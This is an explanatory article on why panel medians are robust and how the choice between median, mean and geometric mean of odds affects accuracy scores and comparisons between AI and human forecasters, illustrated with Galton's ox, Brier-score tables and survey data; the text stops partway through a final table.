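# Panel Medians in Forecasting: Why They Are Robust and How They Affect Comparisons Between AI and Human Forecasters

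## Panels, forecasts and accuracy scores

A forecasting panel is a group of people or computer models that each forecast the same questions. Central banks poll panels of economists about inflation and growth, and forecasting websites poll thousands of volunteers about a much wider range of subjects. Readers usually want a single forecast, so whoever runs the panel combines the individual forecasts into one, called an aggregate. The two most common aggregates are the mean, or ordinary average, and the median, which is the middle value when the forecasts are sorted.

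The two are often close, and then the choice between them matters little. It starts to matter when researchers use the panel as a benchmark to test whether an AI system forecasts better than people. They then have to reduce the panel to a single number, and an AI can do better than one such number but worse than another calculated from the same answers.

### Number forecasts and probability forecasts

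A number forecast estimates a quantity, such as next year's inflation rate. A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. A dry day does not prove the 70% wrong, so probabilities need their own kind of score.

The Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) reports both medians and means. The Philadelphia Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, polled 32 forecasters. Their median forecast for growth in real GDP (the economy's output, adjusted for inflation) was an annual rate of 2.5% for the quarter. The mean probability they gave that output would shrink that quarter was 13.3%, down from 25.1% three months earlier. The bank labels its tables correctly, but a reader who takes "the forecasters predict" at face value will not notice the switch from median to mean halfway down the page.

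### Computing the mean and the median

Suppose five economists forecast next year's inflation at 2.1%, 2.3%, 2.4%, 2.9% and 5.3%. The mean is 3.0%, and the median, the third value in the ordered list, is 2.4%. Four of the five forecasts are below the mean because the 5.3% forecast pulls it up.

With an even number of forecasts there is no single middle value. If the fifth economist drops out, the two middle forecasts are 2.3% and 2.4%, and the usual convention is to take their midpoint, 2.35%. The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, the FOMC, publishes medians of its members' projections. FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service, uses this convention to define the median in *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections for the Fed Funds Rate, Median*. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) mentions other conventions, such as picking the lower of the two values,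 accepting anything between them, or choosing one at random.

The median is the number with the smallest total distance to the panel's forecasts, and the mean is the number with the smallest total squared distance. In the example, the distances add up to 3.8 from the median of 2.4 and 4.6 from the mean of 3.0. The squared distances add up to 8.76 from the median and 6.96 from the mean. Squaring makes the one far-off forecast count for much more, which pulls the mean towards it.

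The median also has an advantage when the choice of scale is arbitrary. Dietrich and List point out that an average doesn't make sense on such a scale. If seismologists could equally well measure earthquakes on a linear or a logarithmic scale, averaging their estimates would give a different earthquake size on each. The median of an odd number of estimates would give the same size on both, because it depends only on their order.

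### Galton's ox

The argument for the median as a group's verdict goes back to the statistician Francis Galton. In "One Vote, One Value", a letter to *Nature* in February 1907, Galton asked how a jury should settle on damages, or a committee on a grant, when every member has a different sum in mind. He objected to averaging because it "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness", a line Karl Pearson quotes in the chapter *Statistical Investigations* of *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*. For example, a juror who wants absurdly high damages pulls the average up. Galton considered the middle sum fair because a majority would reject any other sum as too high or too low.

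A week later, Galton (1907) published data in *Vox Populi* from a contest at a cattle show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence to guess what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. He reported a median guess of 1,207 lb from 787 legible cards and a true weight of 1,198 lb, an error of 9 lb, or 0.8%.

Those figures are wrong, but they still circulate, and Dietrich and List print them in their 2026 paper. In *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, Wallis (2014) reports finding the organiser's letter in Galton's papers, which gives the weight as 1,197 lb. The true median, the 394th of the 787 ranked guesses, is 1,208 lb. Galton's handwritten draft had the correct median and the correct gap of 11 lb, but miscopied the weight as 1,198 lb. Someone then made the subtraction work by changing the median to 1,207 lb instead of correcting the weight.

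The mean did better than the median. A correspondent named Hooker estimated it at 1,196 lb from Galton's published table and wrote to *Nature* to ask for the exact figure. Galton's reply, *Ballot Box* (1907), gave it as 1,197 lb. This matched the ox's weight to the pound, though Galton, who was still using 1,198 lb as the weight, seems never to have realised it.

In the founding example of the median, the mean was exactly right and the median was 11 lb too high. A median is exactly right only when the guesses split evenly around the truth, but here the one winning guess ranked 353rd from the lowest, so 434 people, about 55% of the crowd, guessed too high. The low guesses spread further from the median than the high ones, which lowered the mean to the true weight. The bottom quarter began 46 lb below the median, and the top quarter only 28 lb above it.

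One ox cannot settle whether the median or the mean is more accurate, and a match to the pound is partly luck. Galton was arguing about what result a ballot should produce, not about accuracy. In the reply to Hooker, Galton declined to discuss the relative merits of the median and mean, except to note that dropping any one guess moves the median by only half a place in the ranked guesses. Popular retellings leave out the argument about ballots. James Surowiecki's *The Wisdom of Crowds* opens with the ox and treats the mean as the crowd's answer. Overcoming Bias' *Author Misreads Expert Re Crowds?* pointed out this switch from the median.

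### Who reports medians now

Economic surveys are the oldest regular users of panel aggregates, but some report the median and others the mean. Chinn (2026), in *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth*, plotted the Philadelphia survey's median and the mean of a *Wall Street Journal* survey as two lines on one chart. This is fine for a quick look, but any gap between the lines combines the difference between the panels with the difference between a median and a mean.

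A median can also come from far fewer people than the full panel. The Philadelphia Fed's 2026 median for the natural rate of unemployment, the rate expected when the economy is in balance, is 4.25%. Of the 32 forecasters, 24 answered that question, and 12 of those said they use the concept. The median comes from those 12, whose estimates ran from 3.70% to 4.50%.

Surveys of AI researchers also commonly report medians, for instance of the year in which machines will match people at some task. A practical reason is that some respondents answer "never", which makes it impossible to calculate an average. The median can still be calculated if fewer than half of the panel give that answer.

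Metaculus, a forecasting website, combines its users' forecasts into a Community Prediction. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, this starts from the median of those forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. The weighting makes sense because people do not always come back to update their forecasts.

### Scoring a forecast

The simplest score for a number forecast is the absolute error, which is the distance between the forecast and the outcome. If inflation in the example is 2.6%, the panel median of 2.4% has an absolute error of 0.2 percentage points and the panel mean of 3.0% has an absolute error of 0.4. If inflation is 3.1% instead, the median is off by 0.7 and the mean by 0.1.

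The standard accuracy score for a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for complete certainty in the wrong outcome. Some authors, including Steinhardt and Jagadeesan in their lecture notes *Combining Forecasts (Part 1)*, put a minus sign in front so that higher is better, so readers need to know which convention a table uses.

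The Brier score squares the error so that forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is q and reports p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest when p equals q. Absolute error lacks this property. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% has an expected absolute error of 0.42 when reporting 70%, but only 0.30 when reporting 100%. The same exaggeration raises the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.30.

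Always answering 50% earns a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, which makes 0.25 a useful reference point. The forum post *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* reports that the Community Prediction scored 0.127 across the site's yes-or-no questions but 0.210 on those about AI, even though the site and its method were the same. Two forecasters who answered different questions therefore cannot be ranked by their Brier scores alone.

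### The panel median and the median forecaster

The panel median is the middle forecast on each question, scored as if all these forecasts came from one forecaster. It is different from the median forecaster, the person whose accuracy over all the questions ranks in the middle of the panel.

Here are three people and three yes-or-no questions.

| | Question 1 (happened) | Question 2 (happened) | Question 3 (did not happen) | Average Brier score |
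|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 40% | 10% | 0.127 |
| Ben | 80% | 90% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Carl | 30% | 80% | 20% | 0.190 |
| Panel mean | 67% | 70% | 30% | 0.097 |
| Panel median | 80% | 80% | 20% | 0.040 |

Ben, who ranks second, is the median forecaster, with a score of 0.137. The panel median scores 0.040, better than even Ana, the most accurate of the three. Each person made one bad forecast, each on a different question, so the middle value was never a bad one. An AI that scored 0.08 on these questions would beat every member of the panel and the panel mean, but not the panel median. "The AI beat the median human" would then be true only if it referred to Ben, not to the panel median in the last row.

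Ordinary wording can lead to this confusion. A FRED Blog post describes what "the median FOMC participant" expects for inflation over several years, as though one official held all those views. The figures are separate medians for each year, and the middle value may come from a different official each time.

In a made-up example in Dietrich and List, the panel medians are inconsistent even though each expert's estimates are consistent. Three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which must equal the first two multiplied together. The median output per worker (€106,000) and the median workforce (26 million) both come from Expert 3 and multiply to €2,756 billion, but the median GDP, which comes from Expert 1, is €2,900 billion. The panel means are also inconsistent, with €3,090 billion against €3,016 billion. Metaculus similarly warns that when it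 splits one subject into several separate questions, the medians need not add up to 100% even if only one of the outcomes can occur.

Real panels also show the gap in accuracy. Steinhardt and Jagadeesan scored a class of students' forecasts on five questions. The panel median did better than 68.4% of the students and the panel mean better than 91.5%, while the forecaster with median accuracy in any group does better than about half of it by definition. Five questions from one class are thin evidence on which aggregate is better, but they are enough to show that neither aggregate's accuracy is the same as the median student's.

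*On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) explains that on a single question, the median is at least as accurate as half the panel, because every forecast on the other side of the median from the truth is at least as far off. This guarantee does not hold across several questions. For example, if three events all happen, and each of three forecasters gave 90% to a different event and 40% to the other two, the panel median is 40% for every event. Its Brier score is 0.36, which is worse than each forecaster's 0.243.

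## Why a panel median often beats most of its members

### The guarantee on a single question

The panel median is always at least as close to the outcome as half of the panel's forecasts. At least half of the forecasts are at or below the median, so if the outcome is above the median, none of them can be closer to the outcome than the median is. At least half are also at or above the median, so the same is true of those forecasts if the outcome is below it. If the outcome equals the median, no forecast can be closer.

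Take the five inflation forecasts of 2.1%, 2.3%, 2.4%, 2.9% and 5.3%. If inflation turns out to be 4.5%, the median of 2.4% is off by 2.1 percentage points. The two lower forecasts are further off, as they must be when the outcome is above the median, but the two higher ones are closer. The median is always at least as accurate as half of the other forecasts, and it can do much better. If inflation is 2.6%, for example, it beats all four.

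The proof assumes nothing about the forecasters, so the guarantee holds even if they are unskilled or copy each other. It also holds for almost any scoring rule, because the proof only compares forecasts that miss in the same direction. The rule can use absolute errors, squared errors, or scores that penalize overestimates more than underestimates, as long as a larger miss in the same direction never earns a better score.

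A panel median can beat most forecasters on a question without the panel being skilled. McNees (1992) made this point about economic surveys in *The uses and abuses of 'consensus' forecasts*, calling the success of consensus forecasts against most individuals partly tautological. About a third of the forecasters beat the consensus on any one economic variable. But every forecaster did badly relative to the others on some variable, which could not happen to the consensus. Forecasters also could not have copied the consensus, because it did not exist until all the forecasts were in. They could have copied the consensus from the previous survey, but it was much less accurate.

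The panel mean has no such guarantee. If inflation in the example is 2.5%, the mean of 3.0% is off by 0.5 points and four of the five forecasters are closer. *Wisdom of crowds* (Reia and Fontanari, 2021) reports a similar case from the Philadelphia Fed's survey. In one forecast of US output, about 85% of the 39 economists beat the panel mean because four of them were wildly wrong.

*On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* covers a larger set of 15,455 contests from the same survey, each for one indicator, one quarter and one survey date. The panel mean beat most of the economists in 67% of the contests. The panel median was always at least as accurate as half of the economists, as the proof requires, and it beat every economist in 2.6% of the contests, compared with 1.5% for the mean.

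These are rankings, though, and the differences in accuracy were small. The error averaged 19% of the true value for the median, 20% for the mean and 22% for an economist picked at random. The median was closer than the mean in 50.4% of the contests, about what chance would give. Both papers conclude that crowds owe much of their reputation to people retelling their successes and forgetting the rest.

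### Yes-or-no questions

The outcome of a yes-or-no question is either 0 or 1, so the forecasts can never fall on both sides of it. Higher probabilities therefore earn better Brier scores if the event happens and worse ones if it doesn't. Either way, the middle probability gets the middle score. When a panel has an odd number of members, its median has exactly the same Brier score as the person who ranks in the middle on that question. When the number is even, the median's score lies between the two middle scores.

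On a single yes-or-no question, the median cannot beat more than half of the panel, because all the probability forecasts miss the outcome in the same direction. The median of number forecasts can, because some forecasts may be too high and others too low, with the median close to the truth between them. On yes-or-no questions, the median can beat more than half of the panel only when scores are added up over several questions and different people rank in the middle on different questions.

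Brier scores can be arranged in a table with a row for each person and a column for each question. If the panel has an odd number of members, the panel median's average score is the average of the column medians, while the median forecaster's score is the median of the row averages.

### Beating nearly everyone over many questions

Suppose three events all happen. Each of three people gives two of them a 90% chance and the third a 10% chance, but each person is wrong about a different event. These are their Brier scores:

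| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.277 |
| Person B | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.277 |
| Person C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.277 |
| Panel mean | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.134 |
| Panel median | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.010 |

The middle score in every column is 0.01, so the panel median scores 0.01 overall, while every member scores 0.277. The panel mean is 63% each time, because the one bad forecast lowers it from 90%.

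The example is kind to the median, because no two people are ever wrong about the same event. It is more realistic to let each person be wrong on a random third of the questions, independently of the others. In a panel of three, at least two people will then be wrong together on 7 questions in 27, or about 26%, and the median will be wrong with them. These are the expected Brier scores for panels of different sizes:

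| People in the panel | Panel median | Panel mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.277 | 0.277 |
| 3 | 0.217 | 0.182 |
| 9 | 0.126 | 0.150 |
| 101 | 0.010 | 0.136 |

Suppose every forecast is either 90% or 10%, and two-thirds of forecasters are on the right side, which here is 90%. With three people, the median is only modestly better than one person's forecast and worse than the mean. With 101, the majority is almost never wrong, so the median is almost always 90%, while the mean stays near 63%. The median beats the mean in the large panel because of how the forecasts are distributed in this example.

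In real panels too, the combined answer beats a larger share of members over many questions than on a single one. Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, put 1,000 questions to about 1,700 people recruited online, in 50 subjects of 20 questions each. Most of the questions were about facts, such as the population of a country, and a few subjects were about future events. When the answer was a number, they used the median as the combined answer. On a single question, the combined answer was on average more accurate than 66% of the individual answers. Over all 20 questions in a subject, it beat 86% of the people.

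The difference arises because individuals are inconsistent. Someone who does very well on one question often does poorly on the next, while the median is rarely terrible. The size of this advantage depends on the subject. On retail prices, where nobody was reliably good, the crowd's rank was 32 percentage points higher over the full set of questions than on single questions. On country populations, where some people did consistently well, it was only 13 points higher. Simoiu and colleagues averaged each person's ranks rather than their errors, so an absurd answer counted the same as any other last-place answer on that question. Scoring by squared errors would have penalized it far more.

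A percentile like this therefore depends on the number of questions. The figures from Steinhardt and Jagadeesan's class, 68.4% for the median and 91.5% for the mean, were for five questions. On a single question they were 61.0% and 67.8%. Studies that report what share of a panel an aggregate beat are hard to compare unless they asked similar numbers of questions.

### When the errors are shared

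Suppose that two of three people give an event a 10% chance, the third gives it 90%, and it happens. The panel median is 10% and scores 0.81. The panel mean is 37% and scores 0.40. The members' scores average 0.54, so a randomly chosen member would be expected to do better than the median on this question. On a yes-or-no question, the median is wrong whenever the majority is, and it ignores how far away the minority was.

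Larger panels do not help if everyone makes the same mistake. In the earlier panel, each member is wrong on a random third of the questions. If one question in ten also misled every member into saying 10% about something that happens, the median's average score could not fall below 0.09, even with thousands of members. That is nine times what it would be without those questions.

A panel's members can disagree widely and still all be wrong in the same direction. If five economists forecast growth of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% and the economy shrinks, all five forecasts are too high, and so is their median. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026), a study of 15 language models answering yes-or-no questions, defines diversity as weakly correlated errors, not as the spread of the estimates. Douven also expects language models to gain less from aggregation than people may, because people have more varied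 backgrounds and expertise.

Reia and Fontanari tried to measure the effect of shared error. They replaced the economists in 8,650 survey contests with simulated forecasters whose estimates were as widely scattered as the real ones but centred on the true value. The mean of the simulated panel beat most of its members in 99.8% of the contests and all of them in 16.3%. For the real economists, the figures were 66.8% and 1.7%. Shared error does not explain the whole gap, because the simulated estimates were drawn from a bell curve and so almost never included the extreme numbers that real economists sometimes produce. But in 85% of the contests, the real mean was further from the true value than would be plausible if the economists were unbiased.

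People also come to share errors when they see each other's answers. Simoiu and colleagues showed one group the running median before they answered numerical questions, and the crowd's average rank on individual questions fell from the 66th to the 63rd percentile. The drop came from cases where the first three answers, which people gave without seeing anything, were poor. Later respondents stayed close to those answers, and the median did not recover. It did recover in groups who saw the three most recent answers instead. A panel used as a benchmark can avoid this problem by collecting the forecasts before showing anyone the aggregate.

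### What the panel mean guarantees

The panel mean cannot promise to beat half of the panel, but it can promise to be at least as good as the average member under the Brier score. Call one person's forecast p, the panel mean m and the outcome y. The person's error p − y is the sum of two parts, (p − m) and (m − y). Squaring it gives

(p − y)² = (p − m)² + 2(p − m)(m − y) + (m − y)².

Now average both sides over the whole panel. The middle term disappears, because the differences between the forecasts and their own mean always average to zero. The average of (p − m)² is the variance of the forecasts, which measures how much they disagree. This leaves

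panel mean's Brier score = average member's Brier score − variance of the forecasts.

In the example with forecasts of 10%, 10% and 90%, the members' average score is 0.543 and the variance of their forecasts is 0.142, so the panel mean scores 0.543 − 0.142 = 0.401. A variance cannot be negative, so the mean never scores worse than the members' average, and it scores better whenever their forecasts differ. Steinhardt and Jagadeesan derive this inequality from Jensen's inequality, which also covers other scores, including the logarithmic score. Subtracting the variance gives the mean's exact score only for squared errors.

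This guarantee also holds over many questions, because if the mean is at least as good as the average member on each question, it is at least as good over all of them. The median's guarantee concerns ranks, and a good rank on each question does not ensure a good rank overall. This is why, in the earlier example, the panel median could score 0.36 when every member scored 0.243 and the panel mean scored 0.188.

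The median does have a weaker guarantee of this type. Over any set of questions, its Brier score is at most twice the members' average score. This is because on each question, at least half of the members score as badly as the median or worse, and no Brier score is below zero, so the members' average is at least half of the median's score. The median can come close to this limit. If 51 out of 101 members are certain that an event will not happen, the other 50 are certain that it will, and it does, the median scores 1 and the members average 0.505.

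Under the variance identity, more disagreement would make a panel more accurate if the average member's score stayed the same, but that score usually gets worse as the forecasts spread out. Reia and Fontanari found that the Philadelphia survey's mean was less accurate when the economists disagreed more. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.31 for forecasts of the current quarter and 0.14 for forecasts a year ahead.

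A panel can beat its average member and still be less accurate than most of its members, because a few very bad forecasts can greatly raise the average error. This happened with the 39 economists, where the panel mean satisfied the identity but did worse than 85% of them.

### Ranking an aggregate among its members

A Brier score of 0.13 means little to most readers, and the guarantees above give only minimums. Han and Budescu (2019), in *A universal method for evaluating the quality of aggregators*, propose a measure that is easier to interpret. They score each panel member and the aggregate over all the questions, then report the percentage of members whose scores are no better than the aggregate's. An aggregate at the 80th percentile did at least as well as 80% of the members. Because the result is a rank, it can also be used to compare forecasts that need different kinds of score, such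 as probabilities and ranges.

Han and Budescu applied it to data from an earlier experiment. Sixty accounting students saw a year of prices for each of 40 unnamed real stocks and estimated the chance that each would be above $20 three months later. Han and Budescu repeatedly drew random groups of up to 32 students, computed the mean and the median of each group's probabilities, and ranked the results among the 60 individual scores. The last row shows the full panel.

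| Group size | Panel mean (percentile) | Panel median (percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| 8 | 75.0 | 76.7 |
| 16 | 76.7 | 81.7 |
| 32 | 76.7 | 86.7 |
| 60 | 76.7 | 90.0 |

The mean improved very little beyond four people, while the median kept improving. Eight people combined by the median ranked as high as 32 combined by the mean. The paper attributes the median's advantage to a minority of very poor forecasters, who hurt the mean more.

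Those figures are averages over many random groups, and the median of a single small group can be far from the average. The middle 90% of medians ranged from the 50th to the 95th percentile for groups of four, and from the 77th to the 92nd for groups of 32.

The percentiles also exaggerate the difference between the two aggregates. On the 0-to-1 scale, the full panel's median had a Brier score of about 0.064 and its mean about 0.068. That gap of 0.004 corresponds to 13 percentile points only because many students had very similar scores. A comparison should report both the raw score, which measures accuracy, and the percentile, which shows rank among the forecasters.

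An alternative to combining everyone's forecasts is to use only the best forecasters. Han and Budescu tested this by splitting the 40 stocks at random into two halves, picking the top students on one half and scoring them on the other. The top 5% reached only the 64th percentile on the new stocks and the top 20% reached the 77th, while the median of all 60 students reached the 83rd. The students' rankings on the two halves had a correlation of about 0.3, so performance on 20 questions only weakly predicted performance on the other 20.

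The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland (2007) also found that economists whose forecasts were better than average in one year stayed ahead no more often than expected by chance.

Aggregation loses this advantage when one member is reliably much better than the rest. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared 20 language models and a group of human experts at predicting how new ventures would do. Combining them rarely improved on the best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and adding weaker members often made the result worse. Even the best human expert and the best model together did worse than the model alone. The study combined rankings and standardised scores rather than taking medians of probabilities, but a median would have the same problem, because it treats every member equally and the best forecaster's estimate is usually not the middle one.

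*Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018) is the source of the most often quoted figure for the wisdom of a panel. It asked academic experts to predict the results of 15 experimental treatments that motivated people to work at a task, some by paying for each unit of work and others by psychological means. The average expert forecast outperformed 96% of the individual forecasts. This is far better than the variance identity guarantees, which is only that a panel mean will beat the average member. Scoring over 15 results also favored the mean, because individual experts were inconsistent from one result to the next. Choosing experts by reputation would not have worked, because accuracy was not associated with citations, academic rank or field.

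An aggregate can beat 96% of a panel and still be badly off if the whole panel errs in the same direction, as Han and Budescu warn. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) found a shared bias in a larger dataset of 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast predicted well which effects would be large, but forecasters on average expected bigger effects than the researchers then found. Adding more forecasters of the same kind would not remove that error, whether a researcher took their mean or their median.

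The Cleveland Fed's article has a similar warning for economic forecasts. It found little evidence that any of the economists it studied could consistently beat their median forecast. Yet the median year-ahead forecast had been accurate, meaning within half a percentage point of the outcome, in only seven years since 1983, or about 30% of the time.

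## How the median and the mean behave under outliers and skew

The choice of aggregate determines how much harm one or two bad forecasts can do, though no aggregate removes an error that the whole panel shares. Suppose five people put the chance of an event at 2%, 3%, 3%, 4% and 95%. The median is 3%, while the mean is 21.4%, far from all five forecasts. If the fifth person meant to type 5%, correcting the slip lowers the mean to 3.4% and leaves the median at 3%.

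### The breakdown point

Statisticians measure this resistance by the breakdown point, the share of forecasts that someone would have to corrupt to move an aggregate arbitrarily far. For the mean, one forecast is enough. That is a fifth of a panel of five but a thousandth of a panel of 1,000, so the mean's breakdown point falls towards zero as the panel grows. The median's breakdown point is one half. No sensible aggregate has a higher one, because once the bad forecasts outnumber the good ones, no one can tell from the numbers alone which are which.

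If two of five numerical forecasts are absurdly high, the median is the highest of the other three. The median may shift, but it cannot leave the range of those other forecasts unless a third one also goes wrong. In a panel with an even number of members, half are enough to push it out of that range, because the median is then the average of the two middle forecasts, one of which is bad. Even a shift within the range can matter. If a panel forecasts 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, changing the 2 to 95 raises the median from 3 to 4.

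Probabilities lie between 0% and 100%, so one bad forecast can move the mean of five forecasts by at most 20 percentage points, and the mean of a hundred by at most one point. For rare events, one point is still a lot. If 99 people say 1% and one person says 100%, the mean is 1.99%, about twice the other 99 forecasts.

Stray values get into panels in ordinary ways. People type 50 when they mean 0.5, or enter a fraction on a form that expects a percentage. They misread the question and give the chance that the event won't happen, which turns 3% into 97%. In a long paid survey, some people click through without thinking, and some enter 50% to mean they have no idea.

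Other outliers are deliberate, like those of Galton's "cranks". Suppose the fifth person in the first example really believes 10% and wants the published figure to be 10%. The other four forecasts add up to 12, so reporting 38% brings the mean to 10%. Nothing the fifth person could report would move the median from 3%. More generally, in a panel with an odd number of members, exaggerating never brings the median closer to what the exaggerator believes. In an even panel, exaggerating can sometimes help a little if the median is the midpoint of the two middle values. With forecasts of 2, 3, 5 and 9, the median is 4, and the person who believes 5 can make it 5 by reporting 7. Using the lower of the two middle values as the median prevents this.

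The median can be unstable when a panel splits into two camps of nearly equal size. If 51 of 101 people say 10% and the other 50 say 90%, the median is 10%. If one person switches from 10% to 90%, the median becomes 90%, while the mean rises by less than one point. The median of a split panel can therefore change greatly between two surveys even when hardly anyone changed their mind.

### What resistance to outliers costs

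Steinhardt and Jagadeesan point out that the median uses data less efficiently than the mean because only the middle values count. If a researcher polled many panels of the same size from the same pool of forecasters, the median and the mean would each vary slightly from panel to panel. The median's efficiency relative to the mean is the variance of those means divided by the variance of those medians, so an efficiency below 100% means that the median varies more.

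If the forecasts follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with variance σ², the mean of n forecasts has a variance of σ²/n. The median of a large panel has a variance of about πσ²/(2n). The mean's variance is therefore about 2/π, or 64%, of the median's, so the median of about 157 forecasts is as precise as the mean of 100. The ratio is higher for small panels, at about 70% with five forecasters and 74% with three. With two forecasters, the median equals the mean, so no precision is lost.

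The median can be more precise than the mean when the forecasts have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. For any smooth distribution, the variance of a large panel's median is about 1/(4nf²), where n is the number of forecasts and f is the height of the distribution's curve at the median. A tall peak in the middle therefore makes the median precise however long the tails are, while long tails raise the variance of the mean. The Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, is a standard heavy-tailed example. Another is Student's t, a family of bell-shaped curves whose tails get heavier as a parameter called the degrees of freedom decreases.

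| Distribution of the forecasts | Efficiency of the median relative to the mean | Forecasters the median needs to match a mean of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.64 | 157 |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | 0.96 | 104 |
| Student's t, 4 degrees of freedom | 1.13 | 89 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1.62 | 62 |
| Laplace | 2.00 | 50 |

If forecasts follow a t-distribution with one degree of freedom, the mean of a thousand forecasts varies as widely as a single forecast, so adding forecasters doesn't make the mean more precise. The median still becomes more precise at the usual rate as the panel grows. Real economic panels seem to be on the heavy-tailed side, given the extreme forecasts some economists make.

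Shared error makes the difference in accuracy between the mean and the median much less important. Suppose each forecast is the true value plus an error common to the whole panel and an individual error, each with a variance of 1. Taking the mean or median reduces only the individual error. With 50 forecasters and normally distributed errors, the expected squared error is 1 + 1/50 = 1.02 for the mean and 1 + 1.57/50 = 1.03 for the median, so the median is about 1% worse. Without the shared error, the figures would be 0.020 and 0.031, and the median would be 57% worse. For a panel of five with the shared error, the figures are 1.20 and 1.29.

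Efficiency is therefore a weak reason to prefer the mean in a large panel whose members read the same news. An outlier can still badly distort the mean, because a value that is extreme enough can move it by more than any error the members share.

### Skewed forecasts

Comparing the efficiency of the median and the mean is fair only when both estimate the same value, as they do when the forecasts are distributed symmetrically. If the forecasts have a long tail on one side, the median and the mean approach different values, and polling more people makes the gap clearer.

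Forecasts of costs, casualties or sales are often skewed, because people misjudge such quantities by factors and not by fixed amounts. Someone may be three times too high or three times too low, and the error in the high direction is much larger in dollars. Statisticians often model this with the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the forecasts follow a bell curve. If those logarithms have mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

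median = exp(μ) and mean = exp(μ + σ²/2),

so the mean is exp(σ²/2) times the median. At σ = 0.5 it is 13% higher, at σ = 1 it is 65% higher, and at σ = 1.5 it is about three times as high. A σ of 1.5 may sound extreme, but it only means that about two-thirds of the forecasters are within a factor of 4.5 of the median. If their median forecast for a project's cost is $100 million, the mean is about $308 million, and 77% of the forecasters are below it.

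The $100 million median describes what a typical panel member expects. The mean is more useful to a finance ministry that has to pay for fifty such projects, because the total bill depends on the few that cost ten times as much as planned. Using the mean this way assumes that the panel's disagreement reflects how costs actually vary, which can't be checked from the forecasts alone.

### Which score rewards which aggregate

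The difference between the median and the mean also matters when forecasts are scored. Tilmann Gneiting's *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2011) showed that the score used for single-number forecasts determines which summary of their beliefs forecasters should report. They minimize their expected absolute error by reporting the median of their beliefs, and their expected squared error by reporting the mean.

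Expected absolute error is lowest when a forecaster reports the median. Raising the reported number slightly increases the error if the outcome is below it and reduces the error by the same amount if the outcome is above it. Raising it therefore lowers the expected error only until the outcome is as likely to be below the number as above it, which is the definition of the median. Expected squared error, which the Brier score uses, is lowest when the forecaster reports the mean.

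Suppose a forecaster thinks that a new product has a 60% chance of selling nothing and a 40% chance of selling 10,000 units. The median of that belief is 0 and the mean is 4,000. These are the expected errors for each report, with sales counted in thousands:

| Report | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the median) | 4.0 | 40 |
| 4 (the mean) | 4.8 | 24 |

A comparison between human and AI forecasters can mislead if one reports a median and the other a mean. Suppose a human panel and an AI have exactly the same beliefs, with a median of 0 and a mean of 4. If the panel reports 0 and the AI reports 4, the panel has the lower expected absolute error and the AI has the lower expected squared error. Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance how they will be scored, or asking explicitly for the median or the mean. Many economic surveys ask only for "a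 forecast", so some respondents may give their mean, others their median, and others the most likely value.

Percentage error, the absolute error divided by the outcome, is common in business forecasting, but it favors forecasts below the median because overshooting a small outcome produces a very large percentage error. For a lognormal belief with σ = 1, the forecast that minimizes expected percentage error is only 37% of the median. A forecaster with the lowest percentage error may therefore have won by guessing low.

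These results concern one person's uncertainty about an outcome, which can differ from the spread of a panel's forecasts. Five economists can all give the same number and all be very unsure of it. The results apply to a panel only if the spread of its forecasts approximates that uncertainty well. Then the panel median suits absolute error and the panel mean suits squared error. On yes-or-no questions, the expected Brier score is best when the forecast equals the event's probability, but the results don't show which aggregate of the panel's probabilities comes closest to it.

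### A rare event

Suppose five people put the chance of a disaster at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 30%. The median is 1% and the mean is 6.7%. Forecasters often use a third aggregate for such cases, the geometric mean of odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a forecast p becomes o = p/(1 − p). The aggregate multiplies the odds together, takes the n-th root, and converts the result back into a probability:

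O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and then P = O/(1 + O).

Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back gives the same answer. Here the natural logarithms are −6.91, −5.29, −4.60, −3.89 and −0.85, and their average is −4.31. That corresponds to odds of 0.0135, or a probability of 1.3%.

Taking the geometric mean of odds, rather than of probabilities, gives consistent answers whether a question asks if an event will happen or if it won't. Suppose two people give an event probabilities of 10% and 50%. The geometric mean of those probabilities is 22.4%, and the geometric mean of their probabilities that it won't happen is 67.1%, so the two add up to only about 89%. Using odds gives 25% and 75%, which add up to 100%.

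The three aggregates react very differently when one of the five forecasts changes:

| Forecasts | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
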